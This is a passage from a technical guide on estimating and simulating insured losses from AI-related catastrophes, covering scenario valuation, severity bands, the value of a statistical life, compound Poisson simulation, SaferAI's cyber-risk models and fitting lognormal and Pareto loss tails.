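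The depression figure depends heavily on recovery time. Global GDP fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932, and 15% of today's world GDP is $16.7 trillion. But the scenario describes decades of dislocation, and Stix and colleagues call their estimate extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% below today's level for ten years, the total loss would be $167 trillion.

Each of the 12 scenarios is plotted by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop, on scales from 0 to 100. Both scores come from the same dollar estimate, so persistence adds no information. The scales are also logarithmic, so the $3 billion theft scores 64 and human extinction scores almost 100, although the extinction estimate is about 180,000 times larger. A simulation needs the dollar figures because averaging the scores would hide most of the difference between the losses.

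The plot's error bars are 50% confidence intervals, calculated with the t-distribution, which is standard for small samples. With two estimates, this interval runs exactly from the lower to the higher. A 90% interval would be more than six times as wide. For the infrastructure scenario, it would be $13.3 trillion plus or minus $76 trillion, which includes impossible negative losses. Two estimates provide almost no information about the tail, especially when the analyst has chosen one to be low and the other high. The email and economic dislocation scenarios have only one estimate each and no error bars, which could make them look more certain than the rest.

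### Severity bands

An analyst who distrusts point estimates can instead assign each scenario to a severity band. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use six bands, ranging from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". They argue that broad bands avoid false precision about events that have never happened. Their framework is based on a method engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft.

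They calculate the upper end of level n, in deaths, by multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it):

F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Level 1 ends at F(8), or 21 deaths, and level 2 ends at F(8) × F(9), or 21 × 34 = 714. The next three levels end at 39,270, about 3.5 million and about 503 million. Wisakanto and colleagues round the five limits to 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. They chose the sequence's starting point to give the levels practical sizes, and they justify its accelerating growth on the grounds that AI harms could cascade through society.

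The severity bands give assessors a shared vocabulary, but their boundaries are not evidence of how large AI losses tend to be. The higher bands are also very wide. Level 5 runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, so one scenario in it could be more than 140 times as deadly as another.

When assessors disagree, the framework has them compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that remains. This is a sensible precaution when deciding whether to release a system, but in a simulation it would tend to raise the average loss.

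### Checking assumed losses against real ones

For small losses, analysts can compare their assumptions with actual incidents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses 10,037 entries from a public database of security incidents to check which types of loss occur, and 31 public cases to set the scale in dollars. In one of its examples, an AI agent changes a company's live database without a trial run. A failure would cost $29,200, and the estimated chance of failure is 22.1%, so the expected loss is $6,453.

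An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but the paper acknowledges that this does not confirm the dollar amounts. The paper also reports 500 reruns of its comparisons with altered losses and costs. These reruns can show whether one insurance policy still looks better than another when the assumptions change, but not whether the assumed losses are realistic. The public cases are useful for estimating losses from a single agent's mistakes, but nobody has a comparable set of trillion-dollar AI losses, so figures for the largest scenarios still depend on comparisons with hurricanes, pandemics and depressions.

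### Putting a price on deaths

Economists usually value deaths by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. It is not a price that anyone would accept for certain death.

Most of the boundaries set by Wisakanto and colleagues imply $10 million per death. For example, they pair 20 deaths with $200 million, and 3.5 million deaths with $35 trillion. Level 4 pairs 40,000 deaths with only $40 billion, which is probably a misprint for $400 billion. Stix and colleagues use a figure 200 times lower, $50,000 per death, which they take from Posner (2004).

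The dollar value assigned to each death can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. If a pandemic killed two billion people, the loss would be $100 trillion at $50,000 per death and $20,000 trillion at $10 million. The second figure is about 40 times all the wealth in the world. A value based on small risks stops making sense at this scale, because people cannot collectively pay more than they own. Wisakanto and colleagues also depart from $10 million at level 6, where they pair 500 million deaths with a loss of $400 trillion, or $800,000 per death.

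The lower value per life avoids absurd totals, but it makes the losses from smaller disasters look too small. An accident that killed 1,000 people would cost $50 million at the lower value and $10 billion at the higher. Reporting the number of deaths alongside the dollar loss is better because readers can then apply their own value. Insurers need neither value, since they pay what the policy promises or a court awards.

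Stix and colleagues' estimate for extinction looks precise for the same reason. They average total world wealth, $487 trillion, with Posner's $600 trillion. At $50,000 per death, $600 trillion equals 12 billion deaths, but only about 8 billion people are alive. At $10 million per death, 8 billion deaths would come to $80,000 trillion. The range is narrow only because two rough methods happened to give similar answers.

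### Harms that resist a price

Lost democratic control is harder to value than death because it has no obvious unit. Nobody buys or sells a share of control over a government, so it has no market price. The loss could also be permanent, in which case there would be no recovery time by which to multiply a yearly loss. An analyst could estimate the resulting economic damage, but a country might remain prosperous after its citizens lost all say in how it was run.

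Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study as too uncertain. They include a scenario in which humanity permanently loses control of its future, but they give it the loss figure for extinction because the scenario's author considers extinction the most likely form of that loss. Their set has no loss figure for a future in which people survive without any power.

The email scenario has a similar gap. Stix and colleagues assume that anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among American adults, or 2.74 million people, and multiply by $2,305 in annual medical costs per person to get $6.3 billion a year. The scenario is mainly about people losing trust in one another, but the total leaves out that loss.

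Wisakanto and colleagues grade political and social harms in words. Their geopolitical scale runs from a diplomatic disagreement that leads to small trade sanctions up to nuclear war. This lets the assessment include such harms, but it gives no neutral way to convert them into dollars. The examples for level 4 include both Brexit and the Iraq War, so anyone who put a dollar figure on that level would be relying on a judgement that the two belong together.

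If an analyst leaves out the harms that have no price, the simulation treats their cost as zero. The remaining scenarios may also be atypical. Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be over-represented among their 12 scenarios because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. A loss estimate should therefore come with a list of the scenarios the analyst could not price.

### Recording a range

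A scenario stands for a class of events, and a single figure doesn't show how much their losses vary. It is more useful to record both the median loss and the 95th percentile, which one in twenty such events would exceed.

The cyber figures from Lloyd's imply that if one of the three attacks happens, it has an 84% chance of being major, a 13% chance of being severe and a 3% chance of being extreme. The median is therefore the major loss, $2.2 trillion. The 95th percentile is the severe loss, which must be about $9 trillion for the average to be $3.5 trillion. The average alone does not show how far apart the median and the 95th percentile are.

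When a loss is the product of several uncertain quantities, multiplying their 95th percentiles overstates the 95th percentile of the loss. If each of the four quantities in the outage example has a 95th percentile three times its median, multiplying the four high values gives 81 times the median loss, but all four will rarely be so high at once. If they are independent and lognormal, the 95th percentile of the product is only nine times the median. A loss at least 81 times the median would occur in about one outage in 2,000.

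These quantities are probably not independent, because a serious fault could both stop more work and take longer to repair. If they tend to rise together, the 95th percentile lies between 9 and 81 times the median. An analyst therefore has to record a range for each quantity and which quantities are likely to rise together.

The record should also separate real variation from ignorance. Some outages last an hour and others a week, and more research won't remove that variation. But a survey of the businesses that use the model could narrow the range of estimates for what a day without it costs.

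## How simulation produces a catalogue of synthetic losses

Once every scenario has an annual frequency and a range of losses, a computer can build the synthetic loss catalogue by drawing events at random for thousands of simulated years.

Ten thousand simulated years are ten thousand possible versions of the same year, usually the next one, not a sequence of future years. Every version has the same AI systems in use and the same businesses exposed.

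### The compound Poisson model

The simulation needs a rule for how many events happen in a year. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If λ events are expected a year, the chance of exactly n is

P(N = n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

The total loss is then the sum of N independent draws from the severity distribution, which makes this a compound Poisson model. The model also assumes that the size of a loss does not depend on the number of events. Carpenter and colleagues take the model from cyber insurance and call it simplistic. AI events could easily violate its assumptions, for example if one successful attack inspires imitators, but more complicated models need more inputs, which would also have to be guessed.

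The mean and variance of the annual loss X have simple formulas:

E(X) = λ E(Z)

Var(X) = λ [Var(Z) + E(Z)²]

The mean annual loss is frequency times mean severity. The annual loss varies because events differ in size, which contributes the severity variance to the total variance, and because some years have more events than others, which contributes the squared mean severity. Even if every event cost exactly $10 billion, the annual loss would vary, because most years would have no event and a few would have one or two.

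### A catalogue of four scenarios

Suppose an analyst has only four scenarios, each with a fixed loss. All the figures are invented.

| Scenario | Loss per event | Events a year | Share of events | Expected annual loss | Share of expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | 0.10 | 79.7% | $0.1 billion | 3% |
| B | $10 billion | 0.02 | 15.9% | $0.2 billion | 6% |
| C | $100 billion | 0.005 | 4.0% | $0.5 billion | 15% |
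| D | $5,000 billion | 0.0005 | 0.4% | $2.5 billion | 76% |
| Total | | 0.1255 | 100% | $3.3 billion | 100% |

The computer simulates them as follows:

1. Draw the number of events in the year from a Poisson distribution with λ = 0.1255.
2. Draw a scenario for each event, with a probability equal to its share of all events.
3. Draw a loss for each event from its scenario's range.
4. Add up the year's losses, and note the largest one.
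5. Repeat for as many years as needed.
6. Sort the years from worst to best.

For the first step, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. The year has no event if the number is below 0.882, one event if it is between 0.882 and 0.993, and two or more if it is above 0.993. A second random number selects the scenario: A below 0.797, B from 0.797 to 0.956, C from 0.956 to 0.996, and D above 0.996. Four simulated years might look like this.

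| Year | First number | Events | Second number | Scenario | Year's total | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0 | – | – | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.935 | 1 | 0.631 | A | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0 | – | – | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.214 and 0.887 | A and B | $11 billion | $10 billion |

The third step is trivial here because each scenario has a single loss. If the analyst had recorded a median and a 95th percentile instead, the computer would draw from a distribution that matches both. This usually raises the expected loss. A lognormal distribution with a median of $10 billion and a 95th percentile of $30 billion has a mean of about $12.5 billion, because the large losses pull the mean above the median.

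About 88% of the years in this catalogue have no loss. The mean severity is $26.3 billion, which is the mean annual loss of $3.3 billion divided by 0.1255 events per year. No scenario costs close to that amount, and about 96% of events cost less. The standard deviation of the annual loss is $112 billion, 34 times the mean, and scenario D accounts for more than 99% of the variance.

The 1-in-200-year loss is only $100 billion, because events that cost at least that much happen 0.0055 times a year, or about once in 182 years, while D happens once in 2,000. An insurer with enough capital for the 1-in-200-year loss could cover C but only 2% of D. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, is about $590 billion because D occurs in a tenth of those years.

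The choice of severity distribution matters as much as the list of scenarios. The exponential, one of the simplest distributions that Carpenter and colleagues mention, has a thin tail. With a mean of $26.3 billion, the mean severity of the four scenarios, it gives a loss above $5,000 billion a probability of less than 1 in 10⁸². An analyst who replaced the list with this distribution would therefore have removed the worst scenario. Fitting a heavier-tailed curve to the catalogue avoids this and fills the gaps between scenarios, such as the one between $100 billion and $5,000 billion.

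### Sampling error

A run of 1,000 simulated years would contain scenario D 0.5 times on average, with a 61% chance of not containing it at all. A run without D would put the expected annual loss at about $0.8 billion instead of the correct $3.3 billion. If D happens once, it adds $5 billion, which raises the estimate to about $5.8 billion. Runs of this length therefore almost never give an estimate close to the correct figure.

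The estimate of the 1-in-200-year event is also unreliable. It is taken from the sixth-worst year of 1,000, and slightly more than half of 1,000-year runs have five or fewer years with C or D. Those runs would give a 1-in-200-year event of about $10 billion, a tenth of the correct figure.

D occurs about five times in a run of 10,000 years, although it could easily occur three or seven times. The standard error of the expected annual loss, meaning the typical distance between the estimate and the correct answer, is about $1.1 billion, or a third of the expected annual loss. It falls with the square root of the number of years simulated, so halving it takes four times as many years. Reducing it to 10% of the expected annual loss takes about 115,000 simulated years, and reducing it to 1% takes about 11.5 million.

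With four fixed losses, simulation is unnecessary because an analyst can calculate the results by hand. Simulation becomes worthwhile when losses vary within a scenario, when events affect one another, or when an insurer has to apply the deductibles and limits of thousands of policies to each event. Those calculations also make each simulated year slow to compute, so running millions of them may be impractical.

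Importance sampling reduces the number of years needed. The computer generates the rare events more often than they would happen and gives each of them a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose it generates D 0.05 times a year, 100 times the assumed rate, and counts each occurrence as a hundredth of an event. A 1,000-year run then contains D about 50 times. Its contribution to the expected annual loss is

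50 × 0.01 × $5,000 billion / 1,000 = $2.5 billion

which is the correct amount. The standard error of that contribution falls from about $3.5 billion to about $0.35 billion, and ordinary simulation would need 100,000 years to do as well.

Weighting each event is enough for averages and for counting how often events exceed a given size. To estimate the distribution of annual totals, the analyst has to weight whole years instead. Each year's weight is the probability of its events at the assumed rates, divided by their probability at the raised rates. In the example, a year with one D counts as about 0.0105 years and a year without D as about 1.05 years.

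### Why more simulated years add no evidence

Importance sampling and longer runs calculate the consequences of the inputs more precisely, but they can't test the inputs themselves. An underwriter guessed that D happens 0.0005 times a year. Using that rate, a hundred million simulated years will produce an expected annual loss of almost exactly $3.3 billion, whatever the true rate is. The true expected annual loss would be $1.05 billion if D were ten times less frequent than the guess, and $25.8 billion if it were ten times more frequent.

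The severity distribution also depends on the guessed rate for scenario D, because it weights each scenario by how often it happens. The mean severity is $8.4 billion with the lower rate and $198 billion with the higher one. An analyst comparing the worst loss with the average loss therefore can't ignore frequency, even when the question is only about size.

The 1-in-200-year loss stays at $100 billion even if D is ten times as frequent as assumed. It jumps to $5,000 billion if D is twelve times as frequent, at 0.006 a year, because D then happens more than once every 200 years on average.

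An analyst can include uncertainty about the inputs by adding an outer loop to the simulation. The computer draws a rate for D from a range of credible values, simulates a set of years at that rate, then repeats both steps. Suppose the three rates above (0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005) are equally likely. The average rate is then 0.00185, and the expected annual loss is about $10 billion, three times the figure for the middle rate alone. The estimate rises even though the uncertainty is a factor of ten in each direction, because the highest rate adds much more to the average than the lowest takes away. The outer loop shows how uncertainty about the rate affects the results, but the analyst still has to judge which rates are credible.

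### Losses with a shared cause

The four scenarios treat each event's loss as one number, but most real losses are the sum of many firms' losses. The tail of that sum depends on whether the firms fail separately or together.

If 100 firms each have a 1% chance of an AI failure in a given year, the expected number of failures is one, whatever the relationship between them. If the failures are independent, the 99.5th percentile is four firms, and the chance that all 100 fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If all the firms use the same AI model and fail only when it does, all 100 fail in 1% of years and none fail in the other 99%, so the 99.5th percentile is 100 firms.

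The shared cause can also make the risk look smaller. At the 98th percentile, three of the independent firms fail, but none of the firms that share a model do. An insurer with a few years of low claims could conclude that firms using the same model are unusually safe.

Partial dependence is more realistic, but it can have no effect on the 1-in-200-year figure. Suppose the shared model has a 0.4% annual chance of a failure that affects all 100 firms, and separate faults make up the rest of each firm's 1%. The 99.5th percentile is still four firms, the same as with full independence, because the shared failure happens only once in 250 years. If the shared model's chance of failing is 0.6%, the percentile is 100. The expected shortfall is a better warning of the shared failure, since it is already about 81 firms when the chance is 0.4%.

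The computer first draws the shared cause, then draws each firm's outcome given that cause. This requires the analyst to know what the firms have in common. When the cause is unknown, the analyst can use a copula, a function that links several distributions so that their high values tend to occur together, while leaving each distribution unchanged. The analyst still has to choose how strong the link is in the tail, where there is hardly any data.

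### Casualty catastrophe models

Insurers already simulate casualty catastrophes, which are similar in structure to AI-caused catastrophes. Casualty insurance covers a policyholder's legal liability to other people, and a casualty catastrophe happens when one product or practice leads to claims against many policyholders. Asbestos is the standard example. Manufacturers, shipyards and builders all faced claims, often decades after workers had inhaled the fibres, and insurers had not expected such claims when they sold the policies.

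A casualty model uses commercial relationships to identify the companies that could face liability claims together, as a hurricane model uses the storm's path to identify the buildings that could be damaged together. The modeller starts with something that might turn out to be harmful, such as a chemical, and lists the industries that made, sold or used it. The modeller then estimates how many people it could injure, how much courts might award them, and how the courts would divide the blame among the companies. The computer draws values for these quantities, applies the results to an insurer's policies, and repeats the process for many possible harms and many years.

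A fault in a shared AI model could be simulated in the same way, with the model in place of the chemical. Suppose such a fault leads to $10 billion in claims, and courts assign 60% of the blame to the developer and split the other 40% equally among 200 firms that built products on the model, so that each firm owes $20 million. An insurer that covers 30 of those firms, with a limit of $10 million each, pays $300 million.

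The insurer might pay more if the harm built up gradually. If it accumulated evenly over five years, and each year's policy paid for that year's part, each firm would lose $4 million a year. That is below the annual limit, so an insurer that covered the same 30 firms for all five years would pay the full $20 million for each, or $600 million in total. An annual limit therefore doesn't cap what an insurer could lose from one cause.

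These models are the closest actuarial precedent for AI because they too estimate losses from products that have not yet caused a disaster. In both cases, modellers rely largely on judgement to estimate how often new disasters will emerge. Casualty modellers can at least study asbestos and a few other mass claims to see how liability spreads through an economy. An AI fault might also develop much faster, since a supplier can send the same update to every customer within hours.

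### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt so far to quantify AI harms from scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's general method in six steps. The team chooses representative scenarios, breaks each into parts that an expert can estimate, and estimates the risk without AI. It then chooses an indicator of AI capability, asks experts how much AI at each level of capability would change each part, and combines the answers by simulation.

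In a companion paper from December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine types of cyberattack. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. For each type, the expected annual harm is

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

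The first three factors multiply to give the frequency λ, and the fourth is the mean severity E(Z), so the formula is equivalent to E(X) = λ E(Z).

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Small improvements to each step can therefore make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. For example, an attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time works 33% of the time, but if AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the attack works 59% of the time.

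Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts studied one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They estimated each factor for AI systems able to solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that test hacking skills. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts revised their answers after a group discussion. Ten factors and five levels of capability meant 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different cybersecurity specialists.

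The team then fitted a distribution to each answer. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, they used a version called PERT, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The maximum can matter more to this mean than the best guess does. Suppose one expert's best guess is that an attack would cause $5 million in damage, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $100 million. The mean is about $20 million. If a more confident expert gives the same best guess and minimum but a maximum of $15 million, the mean is only $6 million.

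In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm was lower with the AI systems of late 2025 than with no AI at all. The language model's written reasons were that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the model often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean. Part of the apparent benefit therefore came from a change in how the uncertainty was expressed.

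To combine the experts' estimates, the computer picks one expert at random in each round of the simulation and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, which keeps a pessimist's numbers together. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks that cost $1 million each, and another expects 100 attacks that cost $10 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, with an average of $505 million. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would fall to about $303 million, and the $1 billion result would come up half as often.

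The method misses other kinds of dependence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but that their simulation does not link those two factors.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm, with the largest proportional increase for amateur phishing. AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks raised the risk further. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results for "current" AI are also a year old.

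In the ransomware scenario, the estimated increase in risk depended heavily on whether the inputs came from human experts or a language model. The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, the total would be 37 times lower if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower. In the actual results, the increase in risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the language model's.

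The human experts also disagreed among themselves, mostly about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The combined distribution of their estimates was so skewed that its mean was above its 75th percentile. The middle half of the distribution therefore leaves out the high values that determine the average.

Some of the experts' confidence was poorly founded. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average ought to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, with 1 being a perfect match. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without it.

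Limited evidence suggests that expert review catches large errors. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. However, the test involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, for which some historical data exists. Nobody can check estimates for more capable future AI in this way.

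### Expected harm and actual losses

Each round of SaferAI's simulation draws one value for every factor and multiplies them to get an expected annual harm. The results vary only because the factors are uncertain. The simulation leaves out random variation from year to year, so it does not produce a synthetic loss catalogue.

In the four-scenario catalogue, if the rate of D could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.005, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from $1.05 billion to $25.8 billion. A simulation of SaferAI's type would report a distribution of expected losses over that range, with a maximum of $25.8 billion, even though a year in which D happens costs at least $5,000 billion.

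The omission matters little for common attacks. If every event costs the same, the standard deviation of the annual loss is the mean divided by the square root of λ. This is 1% of the mean for 10,000 successful attacks a year, so the actual loss will be close to the mean, but it is ten times the mean for one successful attack every hundred years. SaferAI's approach therefore suits ransomware against small businesses much better than sabotage of a large power plant.

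Murray and colleagues say in their abstract that the method supports claims of the form "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". For rare attacks, such claims require simulating individual years as well as uncertain factors. Murray and colleagues list an outer and inner loop for doing this as a possible extension, but leave it out to keep the first version simple.

The PERT distribution also limits the size of modelled losses, because it cannot produce a value above its maximum. In both papers, the SaferAI team warns that the method may handle rare and extreme losses badly, and recommends modelling them separately. They say that damage per attack in particular is likely to have a fat tail. An analyst could still use the experts' means and ranges as inputs to a catalogue, but would need to add a heavy-tailed severity distribution and simulate individual events.

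### A simulation with an assumed tail

A simulation can produce rare, severe losses without providing any evidence about how severe they would be in reality. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) simulated 300 firms over 300 days to see whether insurance would encourage them to adopt AI. The losses started from real tests, in which an AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as tidying files and drafting emails, in an isolated workspace. A program checked the results and gave each task a loss and a risk score z between 0 and 1.

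To turn these into business losses, Yuan and colleagues multiplied them by several factors, including how risky the AI supplier was and how much the firm depended on AI. If a firm's highest risk score in a period was above 0.25, they also applied a tail multiplier:

1 + 12 × [(z − 0.25) / 0.75]²

The multiplier on a failure's cost is about 2.3 at a score of 0.5, 6.3 at 0.75 and 13 at the maximum score of 1. The 12 in the formula is an assumption, and no record of actual business losses supports it. If it were 120, the multiplier at the maximum score would be 121.

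Yuan and colleagues tested their results by varying other settings, including the overall scale of losses by about 10% in each direction, but they kept the tail multiplier fixed. Across three runs each, an average of 4.33 firms went bankrupt without insurance and 1.33 with it, or 13 bankruptcies in total against 4. A different multiplier could change both numbers considerably. Using the same losses with and without insurance is a reasonable way to study what insurance does, but the formula fixed the size of the largest loss in advance.

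## How a lognormal or heavier-tailed distribution is fitted

The four-scenario catalogue contains only losses of $1, $10, $100 and $5,000 billion, so it assigns no probability to a $500 billion loss. To fill the gaps, an analyst chooses a family of curves and finds the curve in that family that best matches the catalogue. The lognormal is a common first choice, partly because a scenario's loss is usually the product of several quantities.

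### Why multiplied factors suggest a lognormal

A loss that is the product of many independent factors is approximately lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is approximately normal. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal if none of them dominates.

Logarithms also explain why dependence between the factors widened the range so much in the outage example. Each of its four factors has a log-standard-deviation of 0.67. If they are independent, their log-variances add up, which gives the loss a log-standard-deviation of 1.34. If they always rise and fall together, their log-standard-deviations add up instead, which gives 2.67.

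Having only four factors weakens the argument for a lognormal. Their product is exactly lognormal if every factor is, but otherwise the approximation may be poor, and it is worst in the far tail because the central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution. If one factor has a Pareto tail and the others have much thinner ones, the product keeps the Pareto tail, however many factors there are. A lognormal can also overstate the tail, because it has no maximum, whereas the damaged share can't exceed 100% and the number of exposed businesses is finite.

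The reasoning also assumes a fixed number of factors. Suppose a faulty software update causes a $1 billion loss, and at each stage the fault has an even chance of stopping or spreading and doubling the loss. The chance of a loss of at least $2 billion is then 1/2, the chance of at least $4 billion is 1/4, and the chance of at least $1,024 billion is 1/1,024. This is a Pareto tail with α = 1, and its mean is infinite. Losses from failures that spread this way could easily have a heavier tail than the lognormal.

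### The lognormal and two ways to fit it

A lognormal loss has the density

f(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. The other main formulas are

median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

q quantile = exp(μ + z_q σ)

Here z_q is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 3.09 for the 99.9th. The mean is always above the median. Half of the expected loss comes from events larger than exp(μ + σ²), and such events become very rare as σ grows.

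An analyst who has a list of losses can use maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the listed losses most probable. For a lognormal this only requires the mean and standard deviation of the log losses:

μ = (1/n) Σ ln xᵢ

σ² = (1/n) Σ (ln xᵢ − μ)²

With no list, the analyst can ask an expert for a median m and a 95th percentile q, and solve for the parameters:

μ = ln m

σ = (ln q − ln m) / 1.645

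Suppose the expert puts the median at $10 billion. The rest of the distribution then depends on the second answer.

| 95th percentile | σ | Mean | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.67 | $12.5 billion | $79 billion |
| $100 billion | 1.40 | $26.6 billion | $756 billion |
| $300 billion | 2.07 | $84.8 billion | $5,960 billion |

Increasing the expert's 95th percentile tenfold multiplies the 99.9th percentile by about 75. Few people can reliably tell a 1-in-20 loss from a 1-in-50 one, so errors of this size are likely.

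Two answers also aren't enough to tell whether the lognormal is the right family, because a lognormal always fits them exactly and other distributions can too. For example, a median of $10 billion and a 95th percentile of $100 billion also fit a Pareto distribution that starts at $5 billion and has α = 1. Its 99.9th percentile is $5,000 billion instead of the lognormal's $756 billion, and its mean is infinite instead of $26.6 billion. Asking the expert for a 99th percentile as well would help distinguish the two, since it is about $260 billion under the lognormal and $500 billion under the Pareto.

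### Fitting the four-scenario catalogue

Each scenario in the catalogue has to count in proportion to its annual rate, because A happens 200 times as often as D. The analyst therefore replaces 1/n in the maximum likelihood formulas with each scenario's share of events.

| Scenario | Share of events | ln(loss in $ billions) | Contribution to μ | Contribution to σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1 billion | 79.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.272 |
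| B: $10 billion | 15.9% | 2.303 | 0.367 | 0.470 |
| C: $100 billion | 4.0% | 4.605 | 0.183 | 0.644 |
| D: $5,000 billion | 0.4% | 8.517 | 0.034 | 0.251 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.584 | 1.637 |

The fitted lognormal has μ = 0.58 and σ = 1.28. (If the analyst forgot the weights and counted the four scenarios equally, the fitted mean would be more than $6 trillion.)

The fit is poor for the largest losses, which matter most. The fitted mean is $4.1 billion, compared with a mean severity of $26.3 billion in the catalogue. The fitted curve gives a loss of $5,000 billion or more a probability of about 3 in 10 billion per event, compared with 0.4% in the catalogue. Even for losses at least as large as the $100 billion scenario, the curve gives a probability of 0.08%, compared with 4.4% in the catalogue.

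Maximum likelihood gives each event equal weight regardless of its size, so common small losses dominate the fit. Scenario D accounts for 76% of the expected loss but only 6% of μ and 15% of σ². If D cost ten times as much, $50,000 billion, the catalogue's mean loss would rise from $26.3 billion to $206 billion, but the fitted mean would rise only from $4.1 billion to $4.5 billion.

The small losses affect even the fitted probability of a disaster. Suppose the analyst lowers the estimated loss in scenario A from $1 billion to $0.1 billion and changes nothing else. The log losses are now more spread out, so σ rises to 2.15. Because σ sets the spread on both sides of the median, the fitted probability of a $5,000 billion loss rises to about 3 in a million, roughly 10,000 times what it was, even though the analyst has no new evidence about disasters.

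One alternative is to choose μ and σ so that the curve has the same mean and variance as the catalogue. This gives μ = 0.78 and σ = 2.23, and a probability of about 1 in 3,800 for a loss of $5,000 billion or more. That is much closer to the catalogue's 1 in 251. But scenario D accounts for more than 99% of the severity variance, so this fit depends almost entirely on one underwriter's guesses about that scenario.

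### Pareto tails and splicing

Above a minimum loss x_min, the Pareto distribution has the exceedance probability

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

Its density is α x_min^α / x^(α+1), and its mean is α x_min / (α − 1) if α is greater than 1. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the maximum likelihood estimate, also known as the Hill estimator. They use α for the exponent of the density, which is one higher than the tail exponent used here. In terms of the tail exponent, their formula is

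α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

with a standard error of about α/√n.

Fitting the catalogue with x_min at $1 billion gives α = 1.71. The fitted mean is $2.4 billion, and the probability of a $5,000 billion loss is about 5 in 10 million. Changing to a heavier-tailed family has not solved the problem, because small losses still dominate the fit.

The exceedance curve gives a much lower α than the Hill estimate. In the catalogue, 4.4% of events cost at least $100 billion and 0.4% cost at least $5,000 billion, so the probability falls by a factor of 11 while the loss rises by a factor of 50. A Pareto tail through those two points has α = ln 11 / ln 50 = 0.61 and an infinite mean. The Hill estimate is higher because it treats every A event as costing exactly $1 billion, the minimum. If A stands for all losses from $1 billion to $10 billion, with similar ranges for B and C, an α between 0.6 and 0.7 describes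 the losses better. The mean can therefore be finite or infinite depending on whether a scenario's figure is the only loss in its class or the smallest, which is another reason to record a range.

A more flexible method fits the tail separately. Extreme value theory shows that, for most standard distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high enough threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

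P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. A positive ξ gives a Pareto tail with α = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ gives a tail with a maximum. The distribution is exponential when ξ is zero. The average excess is β/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

The analyst can then splice this tail onto an ordinary distribution for smaller losses. If a share p of events exceeds the threshold, the spliced distribution has

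P(X > x) = p × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

for every x above u. In the catalogue, C and D make up 4.4% of events and have an average loss of $545 billion. A tail that starts at $100 billion with ξ = 0.5 and β = $223 billion reproduces that average. If the body keeps the average of A and B, the overall mean is the correct $26.3 billion, and changes in the small losses no longer affect the tail.

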